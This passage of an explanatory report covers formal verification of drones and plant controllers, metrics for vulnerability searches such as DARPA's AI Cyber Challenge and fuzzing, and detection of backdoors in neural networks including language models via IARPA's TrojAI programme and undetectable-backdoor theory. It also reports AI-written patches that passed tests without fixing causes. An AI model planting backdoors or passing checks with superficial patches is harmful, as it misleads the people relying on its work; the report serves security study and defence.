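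The engineers rewrote much of the software in Ivory, a programming language that rules out common memory errors. They proved that the quadcopter discards any message that is malformed or lacks valid authentication. The helicopter already had a flight computer and a separate mission computer for the radio and camera. The engineers gave the quadcopter the same arrangement. On the mission computer, seL4 confined the camera software to a Linux partition. Only a small trusted component could pass commands to the flight computer.

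In phase 2, the attackers received administrator rights inside that partition, as if they had already found a flaw in Linux. They used these rights to attack the quadcopter in flight. The camera application failed completely, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

The helicopter underwent a similar test over Arizona in February 2017, with a safety pilot on board. One attack came from a compromised USB device and another from camera software that tried to change the helicopter's route. The attacks took over some subsystems but didn't affect the flight, and the pilot never touched the controls.

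The attackers' final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), describes the security of the finished vehicles as unprecedented against many important classes of attack, but also lists remaining weaknesses. One air vehicle could leave the area its geofence was supposed to keep it in. The attackers could make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its software used a poor model of how quickly it could slow down. The radio links still had vulnerabilities, many of which DARPA had excluded from the programme early on.

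Cofer and colleagues write that the attackers found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. That claim is hard to reconcile with the geofence violation, unless they count only programming errors as vulnerabilities. Fisher and colleagues describe the helicopter's geofence software as proved functionally correct. If that was the geofence that failed, its code correctly implemented a faulty specification.

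### What one exercise can establish

The comparison with the baseline makes HACMS much stronger evidence than a single failed attack. The attackers had shown that they could break into these aircraft, and they had the source code both times. Giving them control of the Linux partition was also a good choice, because the test of seL4's isolation then didn't depend on whether they could break into that partition themselves.

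However, the exercise can't show how much of the improvement came from the proofs. The engineers added authentication, changed the programming language, separated the components and replaced some hardware at about the same time. Authentication without proofs might have stopped the original hijacking of the quadcopter, which exploited an unencrypted radio link. To isolate the effect of verification, DARPA would have needed another quadcopter with the same design and an unverified kernel.

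The helicopter's flight computer kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system that had not been formally verified, and Klein and colleagues acknowledge that no proof covered the security of the whole system. Six weeks without a break-in is also weak evidence of what a larger team could do in a year.

A proof covers every attack that stays within its assumptions, so the most useful thing attackers can do is test the assumptions and the specification. Both vehicle failures that Draper Laboratory describes came from specifications that didn't match what people wanted.

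### Where verified systems fail

Specifications for vehicles and plants are especially hard to get right because they include a model of the physical world. Even with flawless code, the ground vehicle could brake too late if the specification overstated its braking power. A proof that the PLC stops the pump at a reading of 4 metres doesn't protect the tank if the reading freezes.

A second group of failures comes from unverified parts. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the original program. In 2011, researchers reported finding 325 bugs in C compilers using Csmith, which generates random C programs. CompCert's bugs were in its front end, which was unverified at the time, and in its model of the hardware. After about six years of processor time, the researchers had found no errors in CompCert's verified middle of the kind they found in every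 other compiler. The test didn't involve skilled attackers, but unlike HACMS, it compared verified and unverified software directly.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) found a similar pattern in three verified systems that run across several networked computers. It found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. The bugs were in specifications, verification tools and the unverified code that connects the proved part to the rest of the computer.

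The third group comes from false assumptions, which can go unnoticed for a long time because the proof checker accepts them. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a small JavaScript engine with a proof that no input can crash it. The engine writes new machine code while it runs, and the processor may keep using old instructions from its cache unless the engine clears them. The engine did not handle the case where this clearing fails. The proof still succeeded because the first model of the computer had no instruction cache. After Ebner's project corrected the model, the proof failed and exposed the error.

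Attackers can also learn secrets through timing channels, which seL4's confidentiality proof doesn't cover. Programs on the same processor share its cache, so an attacker's program can fill the cache, let another program run, and then time its own memory accesses to work out which parts of the cache the other program used. This can reveal a cryptographic key without breaking any rule that the kernel enforces. The attack was possible in principle on the quadcopter, where the untrusted camera software shared a computer with the component that held the keys. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) presents work on "time protection", which aims to close these channels.

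Users can make false assumptions too. Draper Laboratory found that people who weren't experts in the HACMS tools could overestimate the tools' guarantees. Many of the US water systems attacked in July 2026 had no password on their controllers, and even a perfectly verified PLC would accept commands from anyone who logged in as an operator.

### New programmes and AI-written proofs

The HACMS tools have since spread to parts of the US government and to defence and commercial companies, according to DARPA (2025). The programme had already studied uses in satellites and in operator screens for shipboard control systems. The next large test is on the Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper drone, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software*. DARPA is too optimistic when it argues that verification costs more at the start but practically eliminates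 debugging. Fisher and colleagues advise developers to remove the obvious bugs by testing before they try to prove anything, and someone still has to debug the specification.

AI has changed the cost of the proofs far more than any of these programmes has. The table compares two older projects with two from 2026 in which AI agents wrote most or all of the proofs. The seL4 figures are for its original proof, which has since grown.

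| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof lines per line of code | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 | 200,000 | 23 | About 20 person-years |
| CompCert | 6,000 | 32,000 | 5 | 3 person-years |
| xv6 | 6,657 | 1,600,000 | 240 | 102 days |
| SafeJIT | 6,476 | 485,000 | 75 | 4 weeks |

xv6 is a small Unix-like operating system. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, directed many copies of Claude Code to verify it down to the individual machine instructions. If both researchers worked on it every day, that is about seven months of human work. They found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official model of the RISC-V processor on which the proof relies. They also verified existing code that nobody had designed for verification, which Fisher and colleagues had advised against in 2017 because it was so much harder.

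SafeJIT automated more of the work. One researcher guided Claude Opus 5.5, which wrote the engine, the proofs and the paper. The proofs cover two types of processor.

These projects didn't all prove the same thing. SafeJIT's theorem rules out crashes but doesn't guarantee correct answers. The xv6 theorem limits what the system may print on its console, but doesn't guarantee that it will print anything or that one program's secrets are hidden from another. seL4 has a proof of confidentiality, but it doesn't cover leaks through timing. Even so, the fall in effort from 20 person-years to a few months is too large for these differences to explain easily.

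Success rates on single theorems have also risen. The best earlier result on theorems from the seL4 project was 27%, with GPT-4. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, reached 52% on 660 theorems with a model small enough to run locally. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports up to 77.6%, but on a different set of theorems, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. AI can now do more than these rates suggest, because the agents in the xv6 and SafeJIT projects could break a large proof into steps, check each attempt and try again until they had proved the whole theorem.

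### Has the specification become the main bottleneck?

*Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) describes a system in which proving took over 82% of the machine time and 88% of the tokens (the units of text that a model processes) on every benchmark measured. Checking a single file of proofs about a decompression library can take hours and 20 gigabytes of memory, according to *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026). Larger systems may be much harder to verify, since *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites evidence that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement being proved.

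AI can also write specifications cheaply. *SpecAgent*'s (2026) tool writes them for C programs in an average of 28 minutes and for an average of $0.62 per program. Specifying and verifying one real parser by hand took five months, though that was a complete project and may have been much harder than the test programs. *Specula* (2026) reports a median of $57 and 3.7 hours to model a system and check it for design errors, across 48 systems.

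But a specification that takes little effort to produce may still be the wrong one. A computer can check a proof regardless of who wrote it, but it can't check whether a specification describes what people want. If the same AI writes the program and the specification, both may contain the same mistake. In SafeJIT, the model of the computer contained the same optimistic assumptions as the code. An agent based on a different AI model found two of these assumptions within minutes when Ebner asked it to look for unrealistic ones.

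People also still had to provide much of the structure. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote instructions about three times as long as their paper, and found their agents poor at inventing useful abstractions. For the file system, the agents described every function in terms of raw disk blocks until the researchers made them introduce files and directories. Mistakes in these intermediate specifications are fairly safe, because the final proof fails if the pieces don't fit together, but there is no such check on the final theorem or the hardware model.

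Proving still takes the most computing, but the specification and the assumptions are now what mainly limit how far anyone can trust the result. For a water utility, the hardest part may be writing a requirement about the water in the tank instead of the reading in the PLC, and deciding which sensors an attacker might control.

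## How can the search for software and device vulnerabilities be measured?

Few plants run formally verified software, so most owners depend on someone finding and fixing software vulnerabilities (errors that an attacker can exploit) before an attacker uses them. Useful measures of this work are what share of the existing vulnerabilities a search finds, how many of its reports are correct, and how soon the fixes reach the plant. The number of vulnerabilities found is a poor measure.

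### Why a count of flaws says little

Suppose a security firm examines the firmware of the tank's PLC and reports 10 flaws. The firmware may have contained 12 flaws or 1,000. If a second firm then finds 30 more in the same firmware, its search was longer or more skilful. If the count drops to 5 the next year, either the repairs are working or the utility has cut the search budget.

Searchers also have to decide what counts as one flaw. In the 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest between automated systems that find and repair flaws, one system produced over 1,200 inputs that triggered the same flaw in a program. Another program contained the same error at five places in one function, which a searcher could count as one flaw or five. The number of real, previously unknown flaws found in that final is also uncertain. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for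 cyber defense* (2025) gives 18, while *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)*, by Cen Zhang, Younggi Park and colleagues (2026), counts 25.

The utility can learn more by planting flaws itself. Suppose it plants 20 in a copy of the firmware and pays a firm $30,000 to search that copy. The firm submits 50 reports, of which 15 describe planted flaws, 5 describe real flaws that nobody knew about, and 30 are wrong.

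| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of the planted flaws that the search found | 15/20 = 75% |
| Precision | Share of the reports that are correct | 20/50 = 40% |
| Cost per confirmed flaw | Total cost divided by distinct correct findings | $1,500 |
| Severity | What an attacker could do with the flaw | Differs for each flaw |
| Time to repair | Time from discovery until the device runs a working fix | Differs for each flaw |

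A recall of 75% applies to the real flaws only if they are about as hard to find as the planted ones. The time spent on the search should include checking the 30 wrong reports.

Severity ratings usually describe how much control an attacker gains over a computer. Google, for example, rates a flaw in its Chrome browser as critical if an attacker can use it to run any program with the user's privileges. A flaw that only lets an attacker change one number in a PLC might get a lower rating, but if that number is the level at which a pump stops filling a tank, the tank can overflow.

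### The AI Cyber Challenge

Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems worked without human help for about 143 hours, and each had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in widely used open-source programs. They wrote most of the flaws by hand so that the models couldn't have seen them in training.

Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%, though on different programs. (DARPA's announcement at one point calls the 68% a share of the flaws found, but 43 of 54 would be 80%.)

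The 86% depends heavily on which flaws the organisers planted. Zhang, Park and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same tasks under ideal conditions, and it found 34 of the 63 flaws without any language model. The organisers had made many of these easy to find because they wanted to test the repairs. The competitors' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, mostly where they could see which lines of code had recently changed. The researchers attribute this mainly to language models. Some of these flaws needed an input in a complicated format, such as a PDF with an embedded form, which random changes almost never produce.

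The ranking also reflected how reliably the systems ran. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up, largely because the second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through. A system that reliably applied only basic techniques would have finished in the top three, according to Zhang, Park and colleagues.

Precision was a bigger weakness, especially for repairs. About 84% of the winner's patches were correct, compared with 32% and 23% for two other teams. The systems also had to judge whether each of 13 alerts was genuine, and 8 were. One system judged 10 correctly and another 9, but a program that accepted every alert would have got 8 right.

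Automatic checks don't catch all bad patches. The researchers gave two AI coding agents the inputs that triggered the planted flaws and collected 110 patches that compiled, stopped the failure and passed the program's own tests. Human reviewers rejected 46 of them. Some stopped the failure without correcting its cause, for instance by limiting how many times an endless loop could run. Others changed what the program did. In a PLC, a patch that discards malformed messages could prevent a crash but also discard a valid command to stop the pump.

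This also affects the cost. The language model cost $341 for all the patches, while the human review took two person-weeks. DARPA's widely reported figure of $152 is the cost per successful task, and a single flaw could involve several tasks, such as proving that it exists and patching it. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models. Dividing this by the 54 planted and 18 real flaws gives about $5,000 per distinct flaw, not counting the two years the engineers spent building the systems.

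According to Cybersecurity Dive, the finalists kept searching after the competition, with DARPA paying up to $10,000 per project, and had found 83 vulnerabilities in real software by March 2026. Both results are probably well below what current models could achieve. The coding agents in the patching experiment used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

### What a fuzzer leaves undiscovered

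Most modern fuzzers start from a few valid inputs and change them at random. If a changed input makes the program run code that earlier inputs did not reach, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further. A second program watches for errors such as writing outside the permitted memory. Fuzzing therefore finds crashes and memory errors much more easily than wrong pump commands. A wrong pump command looks like normal operation unless someone has written a requirement about the water level, as in falsification.

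A fuzzer that finds nothing new for a day may have nearly finished or may just have been unlucky. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, estimates how much remains with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. Suppose each test shows one behaviour, such as a path through the program, and after a million tests 20 behaviours have occurred exactly once. The chance that the next test shows something new is then about

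20 / 1,000,000

or one in 50,000. To see why, imagine the million tests and the next one in a random order. The last test shows something new only if its behaviour occurs nowhere else in the sequence. Since any of the tests could equally well have come last, the chance of this is the share of tests whose behaviour occurs only once. The chance of a new flaw is lower still, because most new behaviours are harmless.

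The number of unseen behaviours can be estimated too. If f₁ behaviours have occurred once and f₂ twice, the estimate is about f₁²/(2f₂). Böhme ran a fuzzer for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a program library that reads images:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tested | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input shows a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
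| Estimated number of unseen paths | 1,427 | 107 |

The fuzzer found about 450 more paths between hour 12 and the end of the week, so the first estimate was probably much too high. It found about 300 of them after hour 24, so the second estimate was too low. Someone who stopped after a day would have believed that the fuzzer had found 98% of the paths it could reach, when the true figure was at most 95%.

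One reason for such errors is that a fuzzer becomes more likely to find a given flaw as it runs, because it keeps inputs that reach new code. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this problem adaptive bias. Ten minutes into one run on libjpeg-turbo, for example, the fuzzer had executed 70.5% of the program's statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the fuzzer reached 83.3%.

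The estimate can also be far too high when each test covers many pieces of code. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give an example in which the hundredth test enters a rarely used part of a program and executes about a thousand new blocks of code. The number of blocks seen once jumps to 1,021, and dividing by 100 tests gives a "probability" of over 10. They instead count the tests that contain at least one block seen once, of which there are three, so the estimate becomes 3%. On eight real programs, this method cut the typical error to a fifth of its previous size.

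Even a perfect estimate would cover only the inputs that this fuzzer can produce from its starting files. Suppose the PLC's manufacturer left in a maintenance command that requires a secret eight-byte code. A fuzzer that guesses the whole code at random a thousand times a second would need about 300 million years on average to find it. The estimated chance of finding a new behaviour could therefore be close to zero, even though an attacker who has read the code in the firmware could use the command on the first attempt.

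### The rising cost of new discoveries

Twice as many machines can find the same flaws in half the time, but they find few additional flaws in a given time. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied runs on almost 300 open-source programs and concluded that finding each additional flaw in a fixed time requires multiplying the number of machines by a constant factor. If that factor is two, finding ten more flaws requires 1,024 times as many machines.

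This pattern arises when some flaws are much rarer than others. Suppose one flaw appears in one test in a million, the next in one in two million, and the next in one in four million. Each then takes about twice as many tests to find as the one before. Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by dividing the times from recorded runs by two, four and so on, rather than running thousands of machines. This assumes that the machines share their discoveries instantly. In practice, sharing takes time, so the number of machines needed would rise even faster.

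If the utility's supplier has fuzzed the firmware thoroughly and fixed the flaws it found, an attacker with the same fuzzer therefore needs far more computing to find a new one. But the attacker may use a different method. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the competitors' systems found the 22 flaws within days, although the ordinary fuzzer had missed them and might have needed an impractical number of tests to find them.

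### Capture and recapture

Two independent searches of the same software can show how much both have missed. Biologists count fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one team finds 30 flaws in the PLC's firmware, a second finds 24, and 12 are in both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it has also found 40% of all the flaws, then

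total = 30 × 24 / 12 = 60

The teams have found 42 different flaws between them, so about 18 remain.

The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. With 9 flaws in common, it would be 80, and with 15 it would be 48. The method assumes that the two searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. If the teams divide up the work, so that one examines the web page and the other the network protocol, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

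Shared blind spots make the estimate too low, which is more dangerous than an overestimate. If the firmware has another 40 flaws in a part that neither team's tools can open, the two lists stay the same and the estimate is still 60, but the true total is 100, and 58 flaws remain undiscovered instead of 18.

The AI Cyber Challenge used 63 planted flaws, so the formula can be checked against a known total. The ordinary fuzzer found 34 of them and the competitors found 54, including 22 that the fuzzer had missed. The overlap is therefore 32, and the formula gives 34 × 54 / 32, or about 57 flaws. Together the two searches found 56, so by this estimate only one or two should have remained, but 7 did. The searches weren't independent, because the competitors' systems also used fuzzers and some of the flaws were hard for both to find. One, for example, required the searcher to produce correctly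 encrypted data. Two firms that examine a PLC with similar tools would probably also miss some of the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low.

### Do attackers and defenders find the same flaws?

Repairs also give more protection when attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws, because each repair is then more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker could have used. When the overlap is small, most repairs don't affect the attackers' stock of flaws.

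Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* presents RAND Corporation research on 207 exploits that a private group collected between 2002 and 2016. The exploits used zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) instead counted how often two different parties reported the same serious flaw to the maker.

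| Collection | Flaws | Share found again | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private exploits | 207 | 0.87% | 90 days |
| | | 5.7% | One year |
| | | 40% | 14 years |
| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% | From first report until the flaw became public |
| Android | 352 | 21.9% | Same |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 57 | 3.5% | Same |

The gap is partly due to differences in who was searching. Many people search Chrome and Android for rewards, often with similar tools, and they tend to find the easier flaws. A group that attacks on behalf of a state has reason to collect flaws that others are unlikely to find. The public reports also understate rediscovery, because people have little reason to report a flaw that is already public.

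Ablon points out that RAND compared one private collection with public knowledge, whereas a government deciding whether to keep a flaw secret needs to know what its adversaries privately hold. The 5.7% figure is the median of the yearly rates, so a few years with unusually high rates hardly affect it. In the same data, a quarter of the flaws had become public within about 18 months, which suggests that newer flaws become public much faster.

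Herr and colleagues first reported a higher rediscovery rate, 15% to 20% within a year, in Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*. They later found that Google's automatic testing system had created many of the apparent duplicates in Chrome, and that others came from one person reporting the same flaw twice. Their revised rate for all the software combined was 12.7%.

Both studies predate AI systems that find vulnerabilities. Herr and colleagues note that when a tool is widely available, malicious searchers are more likely to use it too. If attackers and defenders now run the same few models on the same firmware, they may find the same flaws more often than in 2017. That would make repairs more valuable and delays in making them more dangerous.

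### Does repair use up the stock?

Suppose developers add 10 flaws a year to a program, and searchers find and fix 20% of the existing flaws each year. The number of flaws settles at 50, because 20% of 50 is 10. Further searching at that rate only keeps the number steady. If the developers stop changing the program and the repairs introduce no new flaws, the number falls by 20% every year.

The historical evidence is inconclusive on whether finding and patching vulnerabilities shrinks the number that remain. Eric Rescorla argued in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2005) that the long-term benefit of finding and patching flaws was small. Around the same time, statistical models fitted to the record of the BSD operating system suggested that its stock of vulnerabilities was shrinking, but models without shrinkage might have fitted equally well. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered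 Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) considers whether vulnerabilities could be dense in the mathematical sense, meaning roughly that there is always another one nearby.

A particular PLC has a limited amount of code and therefore a finite number of flaws, but it can still have more than any realistic search would find. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* notes that after a decade, continuous automated analysis is still finding flaws in the same programs, including OpenSSL, and argues that each new AI model exposes flaws that could not be found before. AISLE has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the competitors' 22 extra flaws are consistent with it.

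Industrial firmware changes less often than a web browser, so repairs should reduce the number of remaining vulnerabilities faster, provided that plants install the updates. Repairs can also add flaws. In the AI Cyber Challenge, one AI-written patch caused a memory leak, and another made part of an encoding routine unreachable.

### Controllers and firmware

The AI Cyber Challenge provides little evidence about the devices that run industrial plants. Its organisers chose two relevant projects, the kernel of FreeRTOS (an operating system for small devices) and lwIP (network software for them), but neither counted towards the scores because the organisers hadn't provided a harness, the small program that passes a fuzzer's inputs to the code under test.

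The closest task concerned GVCP, a protocol for controlling industrial cameras. A flaw was planted in the way Wireshark, a program that analyses network traffic, handles this protocol. To fix the flaw correctly, a system had to understand how Wireshark manages the fixed memory addresses that identify a camera. Such specialised knowledge matters even more in a controller, where an address may correspond to a valve.

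Firmware is also slower to test. The programs in Böhme and Falk's largest experiment ran more than 1,000 tests per second, so a million tests took less than 17 minutes. If a real PLC needs a tenth of a second to process an input and return to its starting state, a million tests take about 28 hours. An engineer can imitate the PLC's hardware in software and run the firmware on many computers at once, but this may hide flaws that depend on the timing of a real sensor. A small controller may also keep running after a memory error instead of crashing, so the fuzzer may miss the error.

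For these reasons, high recall on open-source programs is weak evidence of how well a search would find flaws in the tank's PLC. The utility or its supplier would get a better estimate of recall by planting flaws in the PLC's firmware, including some that change pump commands without causing a crash. Ablon recommends that defenders examine old software versions that are still heavily used, such as those in industrial control systems.

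### How soon attackers get the same tools

A defender with access to the best AI model has a head start only until attackers have a similar one. Open-weight models matter here because anyone can download and modify them, and their makers can't block a user who is planning an attack. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated on 16 October 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cybersecurity by six to seven months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

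These lags are averages over sets of test tasks, so an open model may match a closed one sooner on a particular kind of flaw. Attackers also don't have to wait for open models, since some, like the one at Monterrey's water utility, already use closed ones. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that these abilities can no longer be restricted to well-meaning users. The lag is best read as the longest head start a defender can count on, because attacks may come before it ends.

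### The patching delay

Many plants take longer than that to install a fix. The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran with the US health research agency ARPA-H, produced a patch in 45 minutes on average. But Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* quotes an ARPA-H official as saying that a vulnerability in health care takes 491 days on average to patch, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. Patching times in plants may be closer to those in health care than to those in offices, because installing new firmware can mean stopping the process and testing it again.

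Suppose a supplier uses a new AI model to find a flaw in the tank's PLC and publishes a fix a month later. Its customers install updates only at a yearly shutdown, and their shutdowns are spread evenly over the year. Six and a half months after the discovery, when an open-weight model could find the same flaw, just over half of the customers would still be vulnerable.

The real position may be worse, because publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw is. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after the developers published the fixes in the source code but before they released them to users. The attacks worked against six releases, needed only one click from the victim, and cost about $1,000 each. Many PLC makers publish only finished firmware, which is harder to read than source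 code, but an attacker can still compare the old firmware with the new. Customers who wait a year to install an update leave plenty of time to do this.

A measure of the search should therefore include what happens after a flaw is found. One option is to count the flaws that the utility has removed from its own devices before a working attack exists. Suppose one search finds 30 flaws and the utility fixes 6 of them in time, while another finds 15 and it fixes 12. The first search has better recall, but the second has protected the tank against twice as many attacks. Where new firmware has to wait for a shutdown, the utility can sometimes block the attack earlier by disconnecting the PLC's modem or disabling the vulnerable function. The measured response time should then end on the day an engineer confirms that the attack no longer works on that PLC.

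## How can the search for hidden flaws in neural networks be measured?

A count of flaws is even less informative for neural networks than for software, because a network has no list of separate bugs. If the firmware of the tank's PLC contains an error, an engineer can usually point to the faulty lines and correct them. But when the network that reads the tank's gauge misreads a photograph, the error comes from thousands or millions of parameters together, and no single parameter is wrong. Many near copies of the photograph probably cause errors too, so one searcher could report a single flaw where another reports a million.

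It is more useful to measure what share of the harmful inputs a search finds, how much effort it takes, and whether a repair also works on inputs that nobody has tried. Suppose the network misreads 100 of 1,000 photographs with glare on the glass. The utility retrains it on those 100, and it now reads all of them correctly. On 1,000 new photographs with glare, it misreads 60. The repair has cut the error rate from 10% to 6%, but a second test on the original photographs would have suggested that the problem was gone. (Capture and recapture doesn't help here, because two searchers almost never find exactly the same image and the formula then divides by zero.)

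### Neuron coverage

Software testers often measure how much of a program their tests have run, since a test can't reveal an error in a line it never runs. This measure is almost useless for a neural network, because a single image usually runs every line of the code. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), a test covers a neuron in a ReLU network if it makes the neuron's value positive.

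Full coverage can be very easy to reach. An example is the small network used earlier to explain robustness proofs, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The input (0.5, 0.2) activates both neurons, so one test gives 100% coverage. If the requirement is that the output never exceeds 1.15, this test passes with an output of 1.0, but every input with x₁ = 0.6 breaks the requirement with an output of 1.2.

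Larger networks show the same weakness, though the figures vary widely. In *DeepXplore*, 10,000 handwritten digits covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all the neurons, and adds that faults were still found after coverage reached 100%. Researchers choose how strongly a neuron must respond to count as covered, which may explain part of the difference in coverage.

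*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether raising coverage finds more or better faults. The researchers took programs that search for inputs a network misclassifies and added a reward for activating more neurons. Raising coverage exposed fewer faults, made the inputs less natural and skewed the outputs towards particular classes. Coverage was therefore a poor target when building a set of tests. *ActGraph* (2022) cites two other papers with similar conclusions, one of which found only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness.

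Later measures consider how neurons respond as well as whether they do. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) cites one such alternative, surprise adequacy, which measures how far a network's internal response to a new input differs from its responses to the training data. Its inventors found that retraining on inputs chosen this way improved accuracy on adversarial examples. But if an attacker has slipped images with a yellow sticker into the training data, a new image with that sticker may not register as surprising. Another measure considers how the responses of a whole layer are distributed, but *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) criticizes it.

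### Backdoor detection with known answers

The yellow sticker is an example of a trigger, which activates a backdoor. Backdoors are easier to study than other flaws because researchers can plant them and then check which ones a detector finds. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, did this in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 19,264 networks, about half of them with backdoors. The smallest were simple malware detectors, and the largest were language models with up to nine billion parameters.

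In each round, teams received labelled networks to practise on and then submitted a detection program. The US standards institute NIST ran each program offline on hidden networks, so that nobody could inspect those networks by hand. A further hidden set showed whether a team had tuned its program to the test through repeated submissions.

The main score became the AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The organisers first used a score that heavily penalised confident mistakes, and the teams spent a lot of time adjusting their stated probabilities to suit it.

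One of the two main methods looks for statistical anomalies in the network's parameters. The other, trigger inversion, searches for a pattern that makes the network change its output on many different inputs. Trigger inversion was arguably the more successful, and the table gives its best published score in seven of the rounds.

| Task | Date | Networks in the test | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
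| Image classification | February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 |
| Judging the sentiment of a text | March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Finding objects in images | February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
| Moving through a simulated world | July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 |
| Recognising malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models is based on only 12 networks. If six of them had backdoors, a detector that misses 39% of backdoored networks would still catch all six about one time in 20.

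High scores are also less useful to a buyer than they look, because half of the networks in the programme had backdoors. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored networks and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If only one network in 1,000 on the market has a backdoor, the detector will raise about 111 false alarms for every genuine one.

The correct answer for a network is not always clear. Reese and colleagues found that networks nobody had tampered with can learn false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that an attacker could exploit like a planted trigger. The scoring counted an alarm about such a network as a mistake, but the alarm could be useful to the water utility, because an accidental weakness can cause the tank to overfill, just as a deliberate one can.

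### Detectors on unfamiliar backdoors

Detectors often did much worse on networks unlike those they had trained on. The evaluators ran detectors from each of three image rounds on the networks from the other two. One team's detector from December 2020 did well on that round's networks but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team's detectors got better at handling networks from other rounds, and some of its February 2021 entries also did well on the August networks and fairly well on the December ones. Moving to a different kind of task, such as from images to text, took the teams a lot of extra work.

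Weaker backdoors can also lower detectors' scores. The language model round only included backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later collected 12 language models with backdoors that worked less often, and tried the four detectors that had scored a perfect 1.00. The detectors' scores fell by very different amounts, in the worst case to roughly the level of guessing. However, in an earlier round on answering questions about a text, weaker backdoors lowered the typical score by less than 0.05.

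A weak backdoor may be enough for an attacker. If it works 30% of the time and the attacker can try ten times, the chance of at least one success is 97%.

### Scoring a repair

TrojAI also tested programs that try to remove backdoors. It scored them on fidelity, which is the share of the attack's success that the repair removes multiplied by the share of ordinary accuracy that it keeps. If a repair cuts the trigger's success rate from 80% to 20% and the network's accuracy from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.75 × 0.9, or 0.675. For clean networks, the first factor is set to 1.

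This last rule makes some results look better than they are. A program that changed nothing would score 1 on every clean network and 0 on every backdoored one. In the language model round, the published averages imply that 9 of the 21 test networks were clean, so doing nothing would have scored 0.43. The best repair scored 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time. Repairs of image classifiers scored much higher, with a top score of at least 0.94, but the winning program had trained on similar networks with known backdoors.

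### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Better detectors can't solve the whole problem. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors can't be detected by any efficient test. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. They consider a customer who pays an outside company to train a network. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any input to make the network give the answer the company wants.

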